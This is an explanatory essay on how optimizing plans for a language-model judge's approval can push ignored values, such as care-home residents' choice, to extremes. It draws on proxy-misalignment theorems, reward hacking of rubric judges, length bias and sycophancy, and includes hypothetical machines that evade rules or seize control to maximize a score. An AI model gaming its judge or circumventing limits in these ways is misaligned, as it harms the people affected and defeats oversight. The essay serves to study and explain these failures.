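# What happens to the things a language-model judge ignores when plans are optimized for its approval

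## What does it mean for a judge to ignore something that matters?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. Language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge can mark thousands of answers overnight, and developers can use the marks to choose between answers or to train another model. The texts may be answers to medical questions, summaries, computer code or plans. The stakes are higher with plans, since somebody may carry out the one the judge ranks highest.

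Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, offers one answer to what a plan's score should stand for. It describes an agent that always picks the action its human operator would consider good "upon reflection", meaning after enough thought and with enough information. Christiano favors this target because people can judge an action without judging the whole future that follows from it. Suppose a machine must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The operator only has to judge which box is likelier to hold the diamond given what the machine knows, without finding out where it is. Since nobody can run an operator's full reflection, Christiano would have the machine learn approval from examples. He concedes that these can come only from a limited kind of reflection, such as a week of work by people with AI assistants.

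A language-model judge's score is a proxy, the quantity that a search or training process optimizes in place of what people want. A feature is any property of a plan or its outcome that can vary, and its weight is how much the score changes when that feature changes and the rest stay fixed. An ignored variable is a feature that people care about but whose weight is zero.

A judge might score plans for running a care home. Residents and their families care about comfort, medical safety and residents' freedom to choose when to get up, what to eat and whether to go out. The judge learned from examples in which plans varied in comfort and safety but always let residents make these choices, so the examples held no information about how many marks a plan should lose for taking the choices away. Suppose the judge ends up adding comfort to safety and giving choice no weight. Two plans might then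 compare as follows, with invented marks out of ten.

| Plan | Comfort | Safety | Choice | Judge's score | Score if choice counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents set their own routines | 8 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Staff fix every routine | 8 | 9 | 1 | 17 | 18 |

The staff-run plan wins by two points, and it would win by the same two points if its mark for choice fell to zero.

A zero weight is harmless for things nobody cares about, such as the plan's typeface. A judge that gives choice zero weight can still reward it indirectly, because residents who pick their own meals may well be more comfortable, but this lasts only as long as choice is a good route to comfort. The definition concerns the judge's scores, not its knowledge, so a model that can write a sound essay on the autonomy of old people may still give autonomy no weight when it marks a plan.

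### How a judge produces a score

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Under a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and explains its reasoning before giving the number. Under other prompts, it picks the better of two responses or compares a response with a reference answer. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting the abilities of judges, points out that the criteria come with the prompt. The same model can therefore judge both care-home plans and school essays, but its verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and chance.

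A rubric judge works through a written list of weighted criteria. In the usual form, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, a language model answers yes or no to each criterion and a fixed formula does the rest. Where all the weights are positive, the formula is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

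In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. On a rubric with one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They also tried asking the model for a single overall rating based on the whole list. This generally trained better models, but the fixed sum makes it easier to see where a score came from. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade research plans against ten criteria extracted from a published paper. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which cover cost and ethical problems, among other things.

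A reward model has no list of criteria to read. Its developers train it on preference comparisons, examples that record which of two answers people preferred, until it can assign a single number to any new answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B),

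where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction at all. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns against reading the raw number as an absolute measure of worth.

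### How selection puts plans under pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects plans for their score. The simplest process is best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* candidate plans, the judge scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this method assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chosen plan's expected score is then *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for a single plan, 0.8 for the best of four and 0.99 for the best of a hundred. Selection doesn't change the model that writes the plans, so a plan that strips residents of their choices can win only if the model sometimes writes such plans.

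Reinforcement learning removes that limit by changing the model itself. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, a judge scored them, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After many rounds of this, a kind of plan that was once very rare can become the normal output. Developers often add a brake, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes as

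maximize (average score) − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. The penalty is optional, and Goel and colleagues removed it because the plans improved without it. In a trial with a small model, an outside judge found 29.7% of rubric items satisfied without the penalty and 23.3% with it.

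Both methods respond only to a plan's score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such a process will often push whatever it ignores to an extreme.

### Where a variable gets lost

Information about residents' choices can be lost at three points between the care home's plan and the judge's score. The first is the description of the plan. A plan may read "breakfast at eight, medication at nine, exercise at ten" with no mention of who decided this or whether anyone may stay in bed. Neither a model judge nor a careful human reader can weigh what the text leaves out, but a judge can guess at it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric judges gave credit for claims a response had never made, because the context suggested them. Similarly, a judge whose examples all came from a home where residents choose might assume that residents choose under this plan too.

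In other cases the plan states that staff will decide everything, but this does not affect the score because the judge never learned to weigh residents' choice. This is mainly a danger with reward models. *JudgeStealer* says that a reward model's criteria are "determined by its training data". *From Approximation to Emergence* says, more specifically, that the score represents whatever the people giving feedback were responding to in the examples that the developers sampled. The people who compared the care-home plans may have valued residents' choices above everything else, but their comparisons would not show this, because the plans did not differ in how much choice they gave residents.

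The scoring instructions can also leave the variable out. If a rubric has lines for comfort and safety but none for choice, choice has zero weight in the fixed sum, however capable the model that checks the lines. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish verifier failure, in which the model misapplies a criterion, from a limitation in the rubric's design, in which the criteria are incomplete. A model that gives a single overall rating can apply standards that the prompt does not name, although a prompt that asks about helpfulness, accuracy and clarity does little to encourage this. Catch-all criteria may also help. Goel and colleagues' guidelines include "no ethical issues", and a line like that would protect the residents if the model counted their loss of choice as an ethical issue.

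Fixing one gap can fail because of another. Adding a line about choice to the rubric does little if the plans leave out who decides, and adding detail to the plans does nothing if the judge gives the new sentences no weight.

### Errors of other kinds

Some other judging failures look like an ignored variable. One is noise. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and picked the best of four for each of 5,000 prompts. It used only about twenty distinct scores, so 67% of pairs tied, and its picks captured just 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. GPT-5 could distinguish answers better than its scores showed. On a separate set of paired answers, asking it directly which was better raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

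Random errors in a judge's scores do damage when plans are selected by score. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item. The top-scoring plan likewise tends to be one whose score was too high, and more candidates make this worse. A developer can reduce random errors by averaging many scores, and can reduce ties by asking the judge a better question. But if the judge gives choice no weight, the average of a thousand scores contains no more information about choice than one score does.

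A judge may also give a feature a weight of the wrong size or sign. The best-known case is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that scored longer answers higher, and in two of their three settings they traced 70–90% of the gain in score from reinforcement learning to length. An error like this is fairly easy to spot, because training pushes the feature steadily in one direction. In one setting the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Goel and colleagues found that their research plans also grew longer, and they imposed a limit of 750 words. Training doesn't directly push an ignored variable in any direction. Plans keep residents' choices when removing them gains nothing and drop them when removing them improves comfort or safety, so a developer who watches for a steady drift may see none.

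Finally, a plan's wording can mislead the judge. A plan could be described as giving residents complete freedom but include a timetable that leaves them nothing to decide. The Arbital essay raises an extreme version of this worry, in which a machine optimizes its proposals so heavily that merely looking at them distorts a person's judgment. Misleading wording about choice raises a plan's score only if the judge gives weight to choice. If the judge gives it no weight, a plan that openly gives staff every decision scores no lower. Better fact-checking therefore helps against misleading plans, but it doesn't make the judge count a variable it ignores.

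Real judges can have several of these faults at once, and a judge can misjudge a feature even when its guidelines list it. The judge that Goel and colleagues used in training had cost efficiency among its guidelines and still recorded an improvement where a stronger judge recorded a decline.

Even if a judge gives zero weight to the residents' choices, a plan optimized for its approval might leave those choices unchanged. We therefore need to know when ignoring something leads to its loss, and what judges tend to ignore. Overlooking a typeface harms nobody, so the danger depends on whether gaps in a judge's training, its instructions and the plans it reads tend to lead it to ignore things that people would be sorry to lose.

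## Why does optimization push an ignored variable to an extreme instead of leaving it alone?

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may intensely dislike the solution if they care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

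The remark is part of a wider warning, which the research group AI Impacts reprints in *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. Russell also expected any sufficiently capable system to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help with almost any task. An objective can therefore omit a variable and still reward changing it. Russell offered no proof, though, and he said "often" without specifying when the claim holds.

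### Why the highest score tends to lie in a corner

Nate Soares (2015) illustrated the claim geometrically in *The Value Learning Problem*. His example starts from Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a program to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent system to produce as much of it as possible. Soares places the possible outcomes in a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Nearly all of human experience lies in one small region, where the happy-looking objects are people about two meters tall whose lives matter.

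The highest numbers lie far outside that region. A two-centimeter figure needs only a millionth of the material of a two-meter figure with the same shape, so the same material makes a million times as many. The smallest things that can imitate a smile also have little moral worth. Hibbard's goal includes only the number, so size and worth matter only through their effect on it. Hibbard later accepted that the proposal had this flaw.

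*Edge instantiation*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same example and names the problem. Edge instantiation means that the highest-scoring way to satisfy a goal lies at an extreme edge of what is possible, far from the ordinary cases people had in mind. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ambiguity. A system that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles would sometimes pick a strange one, while a system that picks the highest-scoring option will do so systematically.

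Soares compares this to linear programming, which maximizes a quantity that changes at a constant rate within a region bounded by flat walls. The maximum occurs at a corner, because from any point inside the region you can keep raising the quantity until you reach a wall. The range of real possibilities seldom has flat walls, and Soares offers the comparison only as an intuition.

The trade-off between an ignored variable and the score drives the variable to an extreme. Suppose a care-home plan can have any safety mark from 0 to 10 and any typeface size from 10 to 16 points, and neither affects the other. A plan can then reach the highest safety mark with any typeface size. The corner rule does not quite explain what happens to an ignored variable, because the corners with the highest safety mark score no better than the points between them. Now suppose that safety and residents' choice both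 take up staff time, so that their marks can add up to at most 10. A plan can then reach a safety mark of 10 only by reducing choice to 0.

### A proof with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model around this kind of trade-off. It has five parts:

- A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each feature that people care about.
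- True utility, *U*(*s*), is how good the state is for people. It rises whenever any feature rises.
- A resource constraint, cost(*s*) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. The cost also rises whenever any feature rises, so all the features draw on one budget.
- Each feature *i* has a lower bound, *b*ᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy depends on only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and rises with each of them.

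The utility, cost and proxy functions are continuous, so small changes in the features never make them jump. The optimizer moves the world through possible states, by any route, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. For a language-model judge, the proxy is the judge's score, and the ignored variables are the features missing from it.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles at some state *s*\*, every ignored feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. If some ignored feature *k* had settled above its lower bound, there would be another state with a higher score.

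1. Lower feature *k* by a small amount ε. The cost falls, which frees some of the budget. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on *k*.
2. Spend what this frees on a scored feature *j*, raising it by a small amount δ. Since the cost function is continuous, some δ above zero is small enough to stay within the budget:

cost(*s*\* − ε**e**ₖ + δ**e**ⱼ) ≤ 0,

where **e**ₖ stands for one unit of feature *k* and **e**ⱼ for one unit of feature *j*.

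3. The proxy rises with feature *j*, so this new state scores higher than *s*\*. But then the optimizer had not reached the highest score, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled there.

The proof holds whether or not the trade is good for people. If giving up all choice over breakfast frees two minutes for medication checks, and those minutes raise the safety score at all, optimization selects the plan without the choice.

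The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that people do not have to value the scored features for this to happen. Optimizing for a judge that rewards something worthless also takes resources from whatever the judge ignores. However, the proof needs a budget that divides finely. If two minutes are too short for any useful medication check, removing the choice gains nothing and the trade stops there. The proof also needs the weight on feature *k* to be exactly zero, because with even a small weight, the first step gives up some score on that feature.

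### What happens along the way

The theorem describes the end of the process, and outcomes can improve for a long time before that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on their screens are limited, which the model represents by requiring that

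A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers optimize A + B. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). If it raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally, it passes through these states:

| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
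| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the budget allows, and then falls to 14.14. The last step is the worst trade-off because it eliminates the remaining diversity and well-being, a loss of 2, for a gain of 0.14 in revenue and engagement.

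The turn happens because the constraint squares each feature. Lowering a high feature slightly frees a lot of the budget, and raising a low one slightly uses little of it. At the start, giving up a little diversity therefore adds about seven times as much revenue. The exchange is one for one at (5, 5, 5, 5) and falls to one-seventh at (7, 7, 1, 1). People would stop trading at one for one, but the proxy keeps rising as long as the trade adds any revenue.

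Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of budget. In their example, optimization helps people while the proxy's two features, revenue and engagement, have higher sensitivity than diversity and well-being, and harms them once the order reverses. Their interactive remedy therefore has people revise the proxy as the sensitivities change. Whichever two of the four features they put in the proxy at the outset, optimization eventually left true utility lower than it started.

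### How bad the corner can be

Theorem 1 establishes where the ignored features end up, but not how much people lose. In the content example, the loss stops growing once diversity and well-being reach zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit.

The condition is that, for any level of utility *u*, the set of states that fit the budget and have a utility of at least *u* must be compact, setting the lower bounds aside for now. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely put it, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.

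According to Theorem 2, this condition holds for every level *u* if and only if optimizing an incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. More exactly, for every such proxy, every feature it ignores and every level *u*, optimization eventually brings true utility down to *u* or lower if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states with utility at least *u* has the highest proxy score among them. If an ignored feature can still decrease from there, moving a little of the budget from it to a scored feature raises the score further. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie outside this set, where utility is below *u*.

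An example from Neth shows the effect of the lower bound. Two features, *x* and *y*, share a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neth sets the lower bound of *y* at 0. The other rows below show what happens with lower bounds.

| Lower bound of *y* | Final *x* | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

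Lowering *y* from 0 to −100 raises *x* by less than a tenth of a point, and the optimizer does it anyway. But if the lower bound on *y* is 0, optimization can improve the outcome. A world that starts at (3, 3) falls from a utility of 6 to 4.25, but one that starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth points out that Theorem 2 establishes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and in a real case they might not be.

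Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat their content example as an instance of Theorem 2, but it fits poorly. A sum of squares grows when a feature falls below zero, so pushing diversity to −5 would use up budget instead of freeing it. The example shows ignored features falling to zero and utility falling with them, but it cannot show unlimited loss.

Compactness can also fail, and then the extreme may be what people want. In another of Neth's examples, the budget requires *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* always takes away one point of true utility and adds two, so the optimizer reaches the best possible state when it drives *x* to its lower bound.

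Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a floor. If utility has a floor, then for a low enough *u*, every feasible state has a utility of at least *u*. With the lower bounds set aside, the set of those states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. But an incomplete proxy can clearly do harm even when utility has a floor.

Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The care home meets the condition if the marks for comfort, safety and choice count equally. The home where residents set their own routines has a total of 24, while a plan with no choice can reach at most 20, even with full marks for comfort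 and safety. Actual Balance is easier to defend than compactness because it requires only a judgment that some losses would outweigh any gain elsewhere. But optimization can cause harm even when the condition fails. In the content example, a feed with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.32, above the initial 16, so diversity does not meet the condition. Well-being doesn't meet it either, but the optimized feed is still worse than the initial one because it loses both.

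### When an ignored variable survives

The model assumes that every feature draws on the same budget, but a variable unconnected to the score usually stays the same, even if people value it highly. For example, a care home's policy on visitors might stay as it is because it affects neither comfort nor safety.

Optimization pushes an ignored variable up when more of it helps the score. Cameras in bedrooms may make residents safer, so a judge that gives privacy no weight may favor plans with more and more cameras. The variable can also be something nobody thought of. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not considered radio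 reception, but it helped the score. It harmed nothing that people valued, as one would expect when the ignored variable is unimportant.

For language models, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the connection with the score as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. They study the tendency of models to agree with users' false beliefs, but their formulas hold for any bounded feature of a model's answers. If a developer keeps the best of *n* answers and no two answers tie, then

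change in the feature's average = *n* × covariance(feature, *q*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *q* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. For reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β, they compare the feature with e^(score/β) instead, and divide the covariance by the average of that quantity. If the covariance is zero, the average does not change.

Whether an ignored variable rises or falls can depend on how strong the selection is. Suppose half of a model's care-home plans let residents choose and score 6. Another 49% are careless plans that offer no choice and score 5. The last 1% are rigid, efficient plans that also offer no choice but score 8. With these invented numbers, best-of-*n* selection gives the following results.

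| Plans compared (*n*) | Chance that the winning plan lets residents choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 1% |

Among most of the model's plans, those that give residents more choice score higher, so mild selection favors choice. Stronger selection picks out the rare plans that score higher without it. A developer who compared only four plans at a time would conclude that the judge protects residents. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is also possible in reinforcement learning, because a few answers with very high scores come to dominate as optimization pressure increases.

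An ignored variable also reaches an extreme only if it can move that far. Best-of-*n* selection can move it only within the range of plans the model generates, and an outside limit can stop it sooner. In the content example, if a law kept diversity and well-being at 5 or above, optimizing revenue and engagement would end at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state for everyone. Neth adds that an optimizer may not have enough control to minimize a feature, since other people and events also affect the world, but thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

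Setting a minimum for the variable itself works better than banning one way of lowering it. Soares notes that a system forbidden to drug people to make them smile still maximizes smiles, and will use the nearest method the rule allows. Yudkowsky describes a machine told to fill a cauldron, which floods the room because more water scores higher. When its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to carry the water. In the care home, a rule that residents must have a choice at breakfast might produce a plan that offers two kinds of porridge and fixes the timetable for the rest of the day.

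Finally, the search has to be strong enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines optimizing power as a number that starts at zero. At zero, the optimizer leaves the probabilities of all outcomes unchanged. Increasing the number never lowers the expected score, and as it grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes with scores close to the maximum. Theorems 1 and 2 describe that limit but give no estimate of how soon a real search will approach it.

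A weak search can be harmless even with a bad objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which, if an objective scores only outcomes, simple or random behavior is safe but a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe. Their example is a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted, let alone one that did serious damage. They also show that the right limit on capability produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5) does in the content example. But it is hard to know when to stop because, as Neth points out, people often use a proxy when they cannot measure true utility, and so they may not notice that true utility has started to fall.

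Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit the search, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. With the invented care-home plans, a quantilizer that picked from the top tenth would have a 90% chance of picking a plan that lets residents choose, even if the model wrote a million plans. This protects residents only because rigid plans are rare. If they made up a tenth of the model's output, the quantilizer would pick only rigid plans.

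### Whether a modest target avoids the problem

The argument so far assumes that the score can always rise further, but many goals may call for only an ordinary amount of something, which an ordinary plan can achieve. For example, a judge might want residents to exercise for exactly fifteen minutes a day. Theorem 1 does not cover such a judge, because it requires a score that always rises with the scored features. Rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria also have a maximum score, so once a plan meets every criterion, taking time away from residents' choices cannot raise the score.

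The objection is sound when plans have certain results. It weakens when results vary. Suppose the judge scores exercise as −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is a resident's minutes of exercise on a given day. If *m* is the average of *v* under a plan, then *v* − 15 = (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − 15). Squaring this and taking the average makes the cross term vanish, because *v* − *m* averages zero. What remains is

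expected score = −(*m* − 15)² − variance of *v*.

A plan can therefore gain by bringing the average closer to fifteen minutes or by making the days more alike. Suppose residents who decide for themselves average exactly fifteen minutes in the garden, with a standard deviation of five. The expected score is −25. If staff make everyone walk there for about sixteen minutes, with a standard deviation of one, the expected score is −2. The staff's plan scores much higher, even though its average is a minute off, because it removes the residents' own decisions, which caused the variation. A powerful system could go much further and take control of anything, including people, that might disturb the number it was trying to hold steady.

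A pass-or-fail goal can have the same effect. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. If the machine fills the cauldron once, its chance of success might be 99.9%. Building more machines to keep refilling the cauldron might raise that chance to 99.99%, so the extreme plan has the higher expected score. Training against a yes-or-no rubric can create a similar pressure. If the judge's verdict varies from one reading to the next, a model's average score depends on how often the judge answers yes, so the model can keep gaining by making a yes more likely.

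Yudkowsky also considers a machine that accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.999. Filling the cauldron and stopping passes this test, but so does flooding the room, so the threshold doesn't ensure that the machine chooses the ordinary plan. It might still flood the room if another part of it ranked the acceptable plans, for instance by how little disk space they took to compute.

The variance argument applies to a language-model judge if the judge scores what happens in the home, or predicts what will happen and penalizes unreliable results. But a judge that only checks whether the written plan includes fifteen minutes of exercise will give both plans full marks. Which plan gets through then depends on the model's habits, unless the judge also scores something else that favors one plan. In a care home, it is likely to score safety, which favors a walk under staff supervision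 over a walk alone.

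## How much is lost, and does a small weight protect what a zero weight does not?

Under Theorem 1, every ignored feature falls to its lower bound, but the theorem requires a weight of exactly zero, so it does not cover a judge that gives residents' choices even a little weight. How much a small weight helps depends on how the benefit of another hour changes as a plan devotes more hours to the same thing.

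### Dividing a hundred hours of staff time

Suppose a care home divides 100 hours of staff time a week among comfort (*a* hours), medical safety (*b* hours) and helping residents do what they choose (*c* hours). Each extra hour on one of these does less good than the hour before. Natural logarithms represent this:

true value = ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*.

Doubling the hours for comfort adds 0.69 whether they rise from 1 to 2 or from 20 to 40. The judge's score has the same form, but with a weight *w* on choice:

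judge's score = ln *a* + ln *b* + *w* ln *c*.

At the highest score, moving a few minutes from one use to another gains nothing. A little more time for comfort raises the score at a rate of 1/*a* per hour, and a little more for choice raises it at a rate of *w*/*c*. Setting these equal gives *c* = *wa*. Comfort and safety get the same number of hours, so

*a* = *b* = 100/(2 + *w*) and *c* = 100*w*/(2 + *w*).

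The last column below shows how many hours would produce the same true value if staff divided them equally.

| Weight on choice (*w*) | Hours each for comfort and safety | Hours for choice | True value | Equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10.52 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.37 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 47.6 | 4.8 | 9.29 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 0.5 | 7.12 | 32 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 9 |

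The bottom row is calculated with a minimum of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, for choice. With a minimum of 0.0001 hours, true value would be −1.39, and it falls without limit as the minimum approaches zero. Residents lose little when the weight is half the correct one. A tenth of the correct weight in effect wastes a third of the staff's time, a serious loss but far smaller than the loss at zero weight.

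The small weight protects choice because the gain per extra hour spent on choice, *w*/*c*, grows as *c* shrinks. Even at a weight of 0.01, the first few minutes for choice add more to the score than the fiftieth hour of comfort. A small weight can also represent doubt. If developers think there is a one in ten chance that choice matters to residents, and no chance that it harms them, the expected value is ln *a* + ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*. The plan that scores highest on this formula sets aside 4.8 hours for choice.

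None of this protection survives if the judge's score is linear:

judge's score = *a* + *b* + *wc*.

With a linear judge, moving an hour from choice to comfort adds 1 to the score and subtracts *w*, however few hours of choice remain. Optimization therefore reduces choice to its minimum for any weight below 1, and a weight of 0.99 protects it no better than a weight of zero. If the true value is still the sum of logarithms, the result is 3.22 at best. It could be lower, because the judge gives the same score however the other hours are divided between comfort and safety.

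The loss also depends on the shape of the true value. If it were *a* + *b* + *c*, every division of the 100 hours would be worth 100 and the extreme plan would lose nothing. Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* makes a related point. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of an imperfect measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimize it hard. Armstrong's example is a robot that can spend its turns in a left or a right square and is unsure which one earns the reward. If every turn in the correct square earns the same amount, the robot should spend all its turns in the more likely square, even if the difference is slight. Armstrong argues that people fear such extremes because they know something about their values that the reward function leaves out. Diminishing returns would be one example.

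Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when diminishing returns satisfy the compactness condition in Theorem 2 and so allow unlimited loss. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and each extra unit of a feature must cost at least some fixed amount. Each feature's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of budget, must never rise as the feature grows and must approach zero. The ignored feature must be able to fall far enough. In the care home, the logarithm of hours can fall without limit, even though hours cannot go below zero.

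Square roots also have diminishing returns, but a term with no hours simply adds zero. Suppose true value is √*a* + √*b* + √*c* and the judge again misjudges only the weight on the last term. If the judge gives choice no weight, *c* falls to zero, and the result is as good as 67 well-divided hours. A weight of 0.1 raises that only to 73. A small weight therefore adds little protection in this home, where a zero weight does much less harm than in the earlier example.

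Rubrics scored by a fixed weighted sum behave more like the linear judge. In the rubrics Gunjal and colleagues use, an important criterion counts more than twice as much as an optional one. If residents' choice is optional, a plan scores higher by giving it up to meet an additional important criterion, so optimization will drop choice whenever that trade is available. If choice conflicts with nothing else in the rubric, any weight above zero is enough to protect it, because meeting that criterion raises the score without lowering it elsewhere.

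### Whether one missing component ruins the rest

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving out a single component of human values can make everything else worthless. The essay is about the long-run future, which Yudkowsky expects to contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail.

The essay describes three minds, each with almost all human values but missing one. The first lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second values the feelings people enjoy but not the reality behind them, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. The third places no value on subjective experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

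Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same month, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would each take away most of the future's expected value.

One objection is that any successful mind would dislike repetition, since exploring is useful. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient maximizer explores only as much as is useful for its goal, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake, so a mind that explores only to find better options may settle for much less variety than they want.

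Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, suggests that leaving out some components does more harm than leaving out others. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a wish-granting machine to move her as far as possible from its center. The wish leaves out her survival, and the machine makes the gas main explode, which throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky then considers rescues that leave her badly burned, traumatized or alone on a desert island. These are worse than a safe rescue, but some are clearly better than her death. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about what a machine would have to value, not what it could understand about human values.

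### Adding and multiplying

If other good things count only when somebody experiences them, a future without consciousness would have no value. The values multiply, so a single zero makes the total zero. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that doing badly on one is enough to lose most of the value. They are concerned with flaws that people could easily introduce by accident, even in a world that everyone approves of.

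For the two care-home plans from the beginning, the marks for comfort, safety and choice add up to 24 when residents set their own routines and 18 when staff do, so choosing the staff-run plan loses a quarter of the value. Multiplying the marks instead gives 504 and 72, a loss of 86%. If the staff-run plan's mark for choice fell to zero, its sum would still be 17, but its product would be zero.

The staff-time example multiplies as well, although its formula is a sum, because

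ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c* = ln(*abc*).

The sum of logarithms therefore ranks plans in the same order as the product of the hours. The product can't fall below zero, which represents a worthless future, while the logarithm can fall without limit. The square-root version adds the terms instead of multiplying them, so comfort and safety keep their full value when choice disappears.

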